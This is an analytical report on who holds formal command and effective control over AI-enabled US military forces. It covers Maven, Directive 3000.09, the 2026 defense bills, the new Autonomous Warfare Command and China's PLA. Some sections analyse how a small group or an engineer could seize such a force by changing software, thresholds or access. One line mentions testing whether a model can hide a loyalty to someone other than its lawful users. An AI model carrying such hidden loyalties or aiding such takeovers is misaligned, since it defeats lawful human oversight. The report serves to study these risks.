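# Who would control AI-enabled forces inside a defense establishment

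## What it means to control a force that runs on software

An AI-enabled force is a set of military units whose weapons, targeting or planning depend on artificial intelligence (AI) software. Israel keeps AI-supported databases that track thousands of possible targets before a war starts, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a London defense institute. The Pentagon relies on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir, for targeting, data analysis and planning. With its help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026. That was ten times the earlier capacity, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank.

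The law still places commanders in charge of such strikes, but their orders now pass through software that other people write, host and update. Some of those people could change how a force acts, or stop it from acting, without holding any rank in it.

### Formal command and effective control

Formal command is the authority that law and regulations give a person to order forces to act. Effective control is the practical ability to make a force act, stop it, or change how it acts, with or without legal authority. In an army of people the two usually go together, but a colonel whose regiment mutinies loses effective control while retaining formal command.

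Military doctrine uses "command" and "control" more narrowly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, in which command combines responsibility, authority and accountability with the work of deciding and leading. Control is a commander's authority over part of what other units do as they carry out orders. Both are grants of authority, and an observer can't tell from either whether the equipment will do what the commander wants.

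Most Western armies say they practice "mission command", in which the commander states the intent and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. This depends on trust between people who share training and a chain of command. When software determines part of the method, the commander is also trusting whoever wrote it, who may be a civilian at a company.

The law of armed conflict holds commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties whatever technology they use, as Lyngaas explains in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. This establishes who is answerable for a strike, but not who could have prevented it or caused a different one.

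### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

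The definition covers some old machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) includes the close-in guns that most navies use against incoming missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon places operator-supervised weapons between these two categories. These weapons can select and engage targets while a person watches and can intervene.

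Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on policy as well as engineering. Anduril, a US defense company, makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as operator-supervised, and its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous in use. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. This matters for control because a person able to change that choice, in the procedures or in the software, could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without building anything new.

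A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, while a person makes the recorded decision. Maven is one, and SAGE, the US air-defense network of the late 1950s, was an early example. SAGE turned radar returns into tracks and highlighted the defenses that could intercept them, and operators then gave the order. It later moved closer to acting, rather than only recommending, when it became able to send updates directly to the units that fired, with no person in between, according to CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank.

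Hepworth and colleagues observe that even software that only displays the battlefield influences the commander who looks at it, though so does every other piece of information. Annett and Giordano (2026) make a stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They argue that AI shapes which options commanders consider feasible by filtering information, and that advantage in war increasingly comes from controlling that filter. Their essay offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because a commander with minutes to decide will seldom look for an option that isn't on the screen.

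Part of the filter is the targeting threshold, a number that determines who or what counts as a target, or how much expected civilian harm is allowed. Suppose a vision model gives every object it detects a score between 0 and 1, and the platform displays only those above 0.8 as possible launchers. Someone who lowers the threshold to 0.6 puts more objects in front of the commander, including more mistakes, even though nobody has issued a new order. Similarly, if someone raises the limit on expected civilian deaths, strikes that the staff would have dropped can go forward for approval.

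### One strike, from sensor to weapon

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) argues that any analysis of human control over weapons should center on military targeting practice. The airstrike described below, which a US staff plans in Maven, shows why. The example is a composite of several published accounts and is tidier than most real operations. RUSI cautions that a seamless link from any sensor through any decision-maker to any weapon is still more a vision than a reality.

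The software first needs data, some of which come from satellites, drones and radars. The version of Maven at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People supply the rest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of staff who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war.

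Somebody must then define what the data mean. These definitions, called the platform's ontology, sort data into categories such as "threat" or "ready unit". Palantir is the lead software integrator for Maven, so its engineers probably do much of this work with military data staff.

Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and mapping, produced these models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the software licenses and managed the text functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that oversight of the whole platform move to the CDAO. Anthropic supplied the first large language models, which help analysts query the data and draft courses of action. Model developers are likely to choose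 the initial detection thresholds, while commanders and their staffs are likely to set the limits on civilian harm.

All of this runs on classified networks, where few outside models can operate. More than 20,000 people used Maven in May 2025, and CSIS infers that about 80,000 did roughly a year later. Each user needs an account, which an administrator can withdraw.

Next a user picks a detected target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. Defense One (2026) lists the people who work with that user: a "weaponeer" who matches targets with munitions, a lawyer who advises the commander on the consequences, planners who turn the target list into a war plan, an operations staff that writes the orders for air units, and the commander, who gives approval.

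The weapon itself is the last step. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a Palantir representative told Rozouvan that the platform can send a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. This is a company's account of its own product. Palantir's British defense lead added that the armed forces decide how much to automate, within the law. Ground crews and the manufacturer keep the aircraft and the missile in working order.

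Each of these jobs includes some mix of four abilities: to order an action, to stop it, to change how the system behaves, and to decide what commanders see. The table lists the likely holders of each ability, based on the work each group does. Actual permissions differ between units and contracts.

| Step | Order an action | Stop it | Change how the system behaves | Decide what commanders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
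| Supplying data | Commanders and intelligence staffs who task the sensors | The agency, company or ally that owns the feed | Technicians who configure sensors and feeds | Analysts who enter, correct or omit records |
| Defining categories | Staffs that commission the definitions | Officials who must accept a new definition | Platform engineers, military or contractor | Platform engineers, through what each label covers |
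| Training and updating models | The government program office | Testers, or a vendor that withholds an update | Model developers | Model developers, through what a model detects or misses |
| Setting thresholds | Commanders, within their rules of engagement | Higher headquarters | Anyone with permission to edit the value | Whoever sets the detection cutoff |
| Running the network | The staff that owns the network | Administrators who suspend accounts or links | Administrators and hosting companies | Administrators who grant access to each feed |
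| Approving the strike | The commander with strike authority | That commander and any superior | Staffs that write the approval procedure | Targeting staff and the authors of the ranking software |
| Releasing and maintaining the weapon | The commander, through a tasking order | The pilot, the ground crew or a parts supplier | The manufacturer and the service's engineers | Crews who report readiness and damage |

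Public debate is mostly about the approval row. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans, not AI, make the lethal decisions, and US policy does require people to select the targets. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing answered that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

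A strike on the first day of the Iran war supports the witnesses' account. A US missile appears to have hit an elementary school in Minab, killing 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Iranian state media. The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, but a fence had separated them for about a decade. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account from three unnamed sources, who said the target-development platform carried alerts that the intelligence was out of date and senior officials bypassed them to save time. The sources also said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the change, but its findings never reached the target database. Semafor's sources blame human analysts and think AI would probably have caught the error. Defense One blames a process that moved faster than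 people could validate it. These explanations are compatible. In all of them, the commander had the power to order the strike, but other people determined what the commander knew. The alerts gave nobody the power to stop the strike, because officials could bypass them.

The ability to change a system can also be separated from the ability to use it. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires regional commanders to use autonomous weapons as the designers intended and the testers certified. If a new version of an approved weapon differs substantially in its algorithms or intended targets, senior Pentagon officials must approve it again. A commander may therefore have the legal authority to order strikes but not to modify the weapon that carries them out, and the engineers who know how to modify it have no authority to order strikes.

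### Who might hold control

Five groups have a plausible claim to effective control. Two of them are field commanders, who give the orders and know the local situation, and central staffs, who approve weapons, write procedures and own networks. Central staffs in the United States may soon own more. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with a first operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

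Military engineers, who work in the CDAO and in software factories, the units that write and deploy code for the forces, can change the software that the other groups only use. Contractors such as Palantir and Anduril often know the software better than their customers do. The fifth group is foreign, because many armed forces buy their systems abroad. NATO members do so with Maven, and Libya's government did with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The supplier's home state may be able to withhold updates, parts or data.

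### Why the number of people matters

A general who wants to seize power with human soldiers needs many of them to obey. Officers must pass on the orders, drivers must drive, and troops must be willing to point weapons at their own government. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. Automation could reduce the number of people whose obedience the general needs.

The clearest figure concerns targeting staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS's source describes that earlier cell as widely seen as the most efficient in US history. The hundredfold cut applies to one kind of office in an exercise, and it leaves out the pilots, mechanics and intelligence analysts on whom both cells relied. It also concerns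 strikes on a foreign enemy, which soldiers are far more willing to support than an attack on their own capital. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator.

Shortening the chain of command does not always reduce the number of people whose consent a plotter needs. If an order must pass through twenty people who can each refuse, the plotter needs all twenty. If software takes over eighteen of their jobs, the plotter needs two. But if that software also depends on a network that an administrator can shut down and a model that a company can withdraw, the number rises to four, and two of them may be outside the chain of command. The number can also fall, because an engineer who can make the software accept orders from someone new might need nobody's obedience. How small a group could take over a force therefore depends on who holds each of the four abilities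 and whether anyone else can block their use.

Several kinds of evidence bear on who controls such a force. Laws, directives and command plans establish who may order, approve or modify a system, and organizational records show who has the staff and passwords to do it. Contracts and software architecture show what a supplier could change or switch off. Disputes over access are more informative, because someone actually tries to refuse or withdraw a service and others try to get around it. Wars reveal what commanders relied on and what they overrode under pressure, though the accounts are usually incomplete and come from interested parties. Experiments can test whether human approvers catch a machine's errors and whether a model can hide a loyalty to someone other than its lawful users. Past coups provide a baseline for how many people it took to seize power when all the soldiers were human.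 Scenario analysis can trace how a smaller group might do it, but cannot show how likely that is.

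## What laws, directives and command plans say

US law gives command of the armed forces to two civilians and a small number of senior officers. No statute gives any part of it to a programmer, a program office or a company. The official texts are therefore fairly clear about who may order an AI-enabled force to act, but vaguer about who may change how it behaves. The Pentagon is now planning a headquarters that might hold both powers.

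### The chain of command in statute

Under Title 10 of the US Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, orders run from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the heads of the combatant commands. Each command directs operations in a region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for a function such as cyber operations. Congress set this chain of command in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and may pass orders along, but the law forbids the chairman to command any forces.

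A combatant commander directs the operations, joint training and logistics of the units assigned to the command, arranges the chain of command below, and can suspend subordinates. The Army, the Navy and the other services recruit, train and equip those units, and buy most of the weapons and software. A regional commander may therefore order strikes using a system whose contract belongs to another part of the department.

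The statutory chain of command applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can bypass a headquarters that objects. National Guard troops are outside that chain, under their governors' command, until the president calls them into federal service.

Military law punishes disobedience of a lawful order, but a plainly unlawful order binds no one, and officers swear their oath to the Constitution. Everyone in the chain of command may therefore refuse a plainly unlawful order, and sometimes must. When software takes over one of these jobs, the duty to refuse is lost unless someone builds an equivalent check into the system.

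### The rule that contractors may not command

A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office reserves certain functions for government personnel, including combat and the command of military forces. The letter still allows contractors to develop options or carry out a course of action, provided that they have no authority to choose the overall course and that an official can override what they do.

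Palantir's work on Maven seems to pass this test, because a commander can reject every target the software offers. A system would pass even if commanders never rejected a target or didn't know what the software had left out, because the rule protects their right to decide without requiring that the decision be well informed.

Commanders have no command authority over contractors. A contractor's employees answer to their company, which works under a contract that only a contracting officer, an official with legal power to bind the government, can change. A colonel can order a sergeant to repair a server at any hour, but can require a vendor to do so only if the contract provides for it. Contractors who accompany troops in the field can fall under military law, but engineers working from a company's domestic offices generally do not.

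### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, when few governments had a written policy on them. It was meant to reduce the risk that a weapon would attack an unintended target or that an unauthorized person would take control of it. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a revision in January 2023. The revision kept the core of the policy, added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and created a working group to advise the officials who review new weapons.

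The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level differs from one weapon and setting to another, and that a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without steering it by hand. The standard can therefore cover both a sergeant who approves each shot and a general who releases a swarm over a defined area for an afternoon, although the second arrangement needs far fewer people.

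An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not choose new targets. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a system on and off, and the hardware and software must resist tampering.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before it is fielded. The directive exempts several classes of weapon from this review.

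| Weapon and use | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, aimed only at objects such as missiles | No |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles, aimed only at objects | No |
| Autonomous system that applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a radar jammer | No |
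| Other autonomous weapons, including any that would select people as targets | Yes |

US policy sets a procedure for approving lethal autonomous weapons, with exemptions for some defensive systems, and has never banned them. News accounts often simplify this. The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, describes the policy as prohibiting lethal autonomous systems that lack senior approval, which is too broad because it leaves out the exemptions.

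The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although the weapon must still pass a legal review. The four officials who have a say over an ordinary autonomous weapon, and the deputy secretary who can waive their review, all work under the secretary and the president. The review offers some protection against a reckless weapons program, since an under secretary can delay a project that nobody has tested properly. It offers much less protection against the department's own leaders, who choose the reviewers or can replace them.

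The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines and systems that are not weapons, so decision-support software like Maven does not need the senior review.

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that in early June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He allowed 90 days for updating the 2023 directive. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Over the summer, Congress and outside analysts were still arguing about the 2023 text. In late July, Just Security saw no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

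A directive is easier to change than a law because the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after making a change. A later provision requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### What the 2026 bills would change

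The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense policy bill, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the bill's number as S. 4784. Much of the text on autonomy comes from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted that text into the base draft.

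The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added engineering requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. Fail-safes must allow manual control. Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic it uses to select targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

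A statutory duty to include a shutdown mechanism guarantees that somebody can stop the weapon, and records of target selection would let investigators find out who had altered a threshold. Once the review process is in statute, a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. These provisions do less to settle who holds the shutdown control. The wording would allow either an operator beside the launcher or an administrator at a distant headquarters, and a plotter would face very different obstacles in each case.

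The bill would give testing, the hardest technical job in the scheme, to the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation, which would have to establish that a system works as expected against an adversary who adapts. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, though Congress could restore the money.

The bill would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

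The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on June 4, after debates that included the Iran war, as reported in Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House text goes further than the Senate's in one amendment, which would require the Pentagon to set policy for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the matching of munitions to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. That description closely fits Maven. The House would leave the content of the policy to the Pentagon, while the Senate would dictate much of it.

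Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a conference in June that law must govern military AI and that an individual Pentagon policy is not enough. He admitted that 36 years in uniform had inclined him to want Congress to leave the military alone. Paul Scharre of CNAS agreed that law is needed, but wanted a general framework loose enough for the Pentagon to keep up with the technology. Neither committee's text was law in June, because the full House and Senate each had to pass a bill and then reconcile the two.

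### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026, Hegseth proposed a single drone headquarters modeled on the Joint Special Operations Command. It would be a sub-unified command, which sits beneath an existing combatant command. In June, the Senate committee proposed a full combatant command under a four-star officer, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Ukraine's creation of a separate drone force partly inspired the plan.

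Sources differ on whether the Senate's proposal requires the command or only permits it. The Arms Control Association describes it as a mandate. Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the amendment, called it "permissive, not mandatory", and the committee's own summary also describes it as permitting the command. Kaine's reading is probably right.

Around the start of July, Hegseth issued a memo creating a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). This needed no legislation. A portfolio manager oversees a group of weapons programs, and this one reports directly to the department's leadership instead of through a service's procurement office.

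Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. It would have "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), meaning some of the powers to train and equip forces that normally belong to the Army or Navy. Hegseth said the department would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and push decisions and money closer to frontline units. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counted the new command as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will also set up its own component command, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported two weeks after the announcement.

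A temporary team called Project Agincourt is designing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. Both report directly to Hegseth, Vincent writes. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's announcement, the two also direct the portfolio manager's office. The same people are therefore designing the command and overseeing the programs that would supply it, without answering to a service secretary or chief.

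West and Strasiser issued a one-page memo on November 30 with dates for the next steps:

- By December 4, 2026, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services to set up career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, confer with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities.
- By January 7, 2027, nominate the first permanent commander.
- By October 1, 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work.

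The memo records that the command's mission has official approval. It also states that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

How much that fallback could achieve depends on the statutes. Vincent reports that a new unified command needs statutory authorization. That need seems clearer for the purchasing powers than for the command itself. Title 10 already allows the president to establish combatant commands through the secretary, as the first Trump administration did when it re-established Space Command in 2019, but Special Operations Command gets its power to buy its own equipment from a statute. Title 10 also lets the secretary exercise his powers through whichever parts of the department he designates, unless a law specifically forbids it. He could probably delegate much of his authority over programs to the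 new command, though he could not give it powers he lacks.

Congress would have two other checks on the command, because the Senate must confirm a four-star commander and both chambers control the money. The Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion in fiscal 2027 for its existing autonomy group, known as DAWG. More than $53 billion of that was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. House appropriators backed only the $1 billion in the regular budget. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that in late October the new command's start-up money also depended on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expected a long process for all of the initiatives from the Quantico speech.

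Contractors also have an official advisory role in those initiatives. Elon Musk, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich are co-directing Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the technology the military will need. Musk and Luckey have no authority over troops, but they are advising the Pentagon on what to buy while leading companies that could sell it.

### One headquarters for drones, for and against

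Supporters of the command mainly cite speed. Every service already has drones, and each buys and uses them in its own way. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, says a single command would standardize how the whole military uses them in combat, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. Committee officials also pointed to Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. They said they learned from it that somebody has to turn purchased drones into trained units that a regional commander can use. The committee also considered a separate military service and the existing structure, and chose a command after what one official called a "very long, very spirited" debate.

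Most of the published objections concern waste. The Pentagon had been considering a cut from eleven combatant commands to eight, and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicted that a robot command would become "a sales team" for autonomous systems. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argued that central control is a poor fit for small drones because they will soon be part of a soldier's personal kit. The objection from David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which takes money from weapons contractors, bears most directly on control. He wrote that the command could centralize control and leave autonomous weapons less responsive to the commanders who need them, and that enemies could exploit the resulting "seam" between the headquarters and the field.

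*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* raises a similar, older concern that networks which let political leaders follow a battle in real time may "overcentralize" decisions, to the detriment of lower-level commanders.

These critics' objection also matters for the risk of a coup, though none of them discusses one. A command that both employed drones and controlled their software would put two powers that now belong to different bosses under one four-star officer. A faction that held that headquarters could give the drones orders and change their software.

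The plans do not clearly go that far. The Senate draft would have the command employ its systems through other commands, so regional commanders would still give the order to strike even if one office managed the software for all of them. The service components would also hold some of the staff and expertise. Much would depend on whether a component could refuse or delay an update from headquarters. Centralization also offers some protection, because Congress can watch one headquarters with a Senate-confirmed commander more easily than dozens of scattered drone offices. That protection lasts only while Congress gets honest reports and the headquarters obeys the law.

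### China's party army

In China, the Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the law on national defense confirms this. The Central Military Commission holds that authority and exists as both a party body and a state body, with essentially the same members. Under what China calls the chairman responsibility system, the chairman, Xi Jinping, makes the final decisions. A US president is also the sole head of the chain of command, but shares power over budgets, senior appointments and military law with Congress, which the president doesn't control.

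Below the commission, the party keeps a second line of authority inside the army. In units of regiment size and above, a political commissar works beside a military commander of equal rank, and both belong to a party committee that decides major questions. Commissars oversee political loyalty and have a large say in promotions. In an emergency the commander may act first and report to the committee afterward. A Chinese officer who wanted to turn a unit against the leadership would therefore have to win over the commissar, deceive him or remove him.

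Xi has relied on more than the command structure to control the military. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior uniformed vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. The army's newspaper accused both men of undermining the chairman responsibility system. Outsiders cannot tell whether the charge was true, but it suggests that the leadership does not think the formal rules are enough to secure obedience.

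AI could appeal to China's military leaders because it might let them rely less on subordinates. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS study of Chinese military writing, describes a long-standing reluctance in the PLA to delegate decisions. Information technology had already encouraged "skip-echelon command", in which a senior headquarters bypasses intermediate levels and directs a tactical unit or even a weapon. Better AI would make this easier, since one staff could follow many more units at once.

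Some Chinese writers expect machines to take over part of the commander's job as well. Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, argued that human minds will fail to keep up with the pace of battle and will have to hand much of the decision-making to intelligent machines. That would take power from field officers but not necessarily give it to the party, because the people who train and maintain the machines would gain some of it. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language articles by military and defense-industry authors, found widespread doubts that the systems would be reliable enough to trust in war.

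These writings are a debate among officers and researchers and do not reveal operational rules. Most predate the current generation of models. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Permission and ability

Official texts are most useful for settling disputes about permission. If a drone unit fires without orders, Title 10 and the orders issued under it will usually show who had the right to command the unit, but they reveal little about who could make it fire.

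CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the effector, the munition or drone that does the damage. It leaves out the software that selects targets and directs many weapons together, where CSIS believes the lethal decision is made. A reviewer using this definition could approve every drone in a fleet without examining the software that assigns their targets.

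Technical records have the opposite weakness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorization to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper is mostly about businesses, but its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. A military network has the same problem with human users. When the secretary relieves a general, formal command ends at once, but the general's account keeps working until it is disabled by an administrator, who appears nowhere in the chain of command.

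The Autonomous Warfare Command's published milestones cover a commander, career fields and buying powers, but they too leave open who will be able to send a software update to the whole drone fleet and who could block one.

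## Military software units and the Pentagon's AI office

Whoever can send an update to a drone fleet or a targeting platform has some effective control over it. Inside the US military, the people closest to that ability are the engineers and program managers of the Pentagon's AI office (the CDAO), the services' software factories and the offices that approve software for use. If they were an independent center of power, they would probably have secure budgets, stable staffs and reporting lines that their superiors could not easily change. The CDAO has largely lacked these, yet in 2026 it took charge of Maven, which more than 100,000 people now use.

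### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to turn AI research into working tools. The center reported to the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In December 2021 Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a successor, the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. The new office absorbed the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists from industry, along with parts of Project Maven and the data platform Advana.

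The CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense on August 14, 2025, when Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor in that post, placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion", and Shanahan, the first head of the old center, said it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. A defense official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the change would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent. He also said the office could concentrate on delivering tools because it no longer had to maintain its own business office.

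The move put much of the Pentagon's central technical staff under one political appointee. Michael also oversees the research agency DARPA and the Strategic Capabilities Office, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. The same page places the Defense Innovation Unit under him, although Congress had required that unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The page's wording, "operationally aligned", may leave the statutory reporting line formally intact.

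At least six people have led the CDAO since 2022, two of them as acting chief. Douglas Matty took over in April 2025 and left about eight months later for a missile-defense project, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Michael told DefenseScoop that good engineers had left because their work wasn't reaching the field, and that industry pay made them hard to replace. The office also lost its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk. Nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service resigned in spring 2025, citing pressure from the administration's cost-cutting team.

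On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its programs continued unchanged, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's new website names two officials, down from nine on its old *Leadership* page. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who held the Maven job. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) had reported Solsbury's appointment less than four months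 earlier.

### What the office gained with Maven

Feinberg signed a memo on March 9, 2026, ordering that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so it no longer has to compete for money as an experiment. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon completed every step by the deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how the memo also divided responsibility for the platform.

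| Responsibility | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Administering and overseeing the platform | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | CDAO's Maven program office |
| Authorizing the platform and its cloud to operate | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Office of the under secretary for research and engineering |
| Managing the contracts | Separate Maven contracts | The Army, through an existing enterprise agreement |
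| Supplying the software | Palantir | Palantir |

The CDAO therefore gained administration of Maven, which typically includes accounts, connections and settings, but not final authority over its security or contracts. The transfer also removed a possible source of disagreement, because two organizations with different bosses had shared Maven since about 2022. Now Michael's organization both runs the platform and decides whether its risks are acceptable, so an official who objected would be challenging their own superiors.

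The CDAO may not keep Maven for long. Feinberg asked Michael to plan how to speed up the Pentagon's effort to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders, and to consider a separate program office for that effort, which would house Maven permanently. The CDAO leads until Feinberg approves the plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Congress can also intervene, as it did in 2022 when it held up an earlier division of Project Maven, according to an official cited in Demarest's *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022).

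For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to give more of the force access to Maven. That sum is large for an AI office but less than 3 percent of the request for the Pentagon's autonomy group. It is also a poor measure of the CDAO's independence, because it would pay for wider use of a Palantir product.

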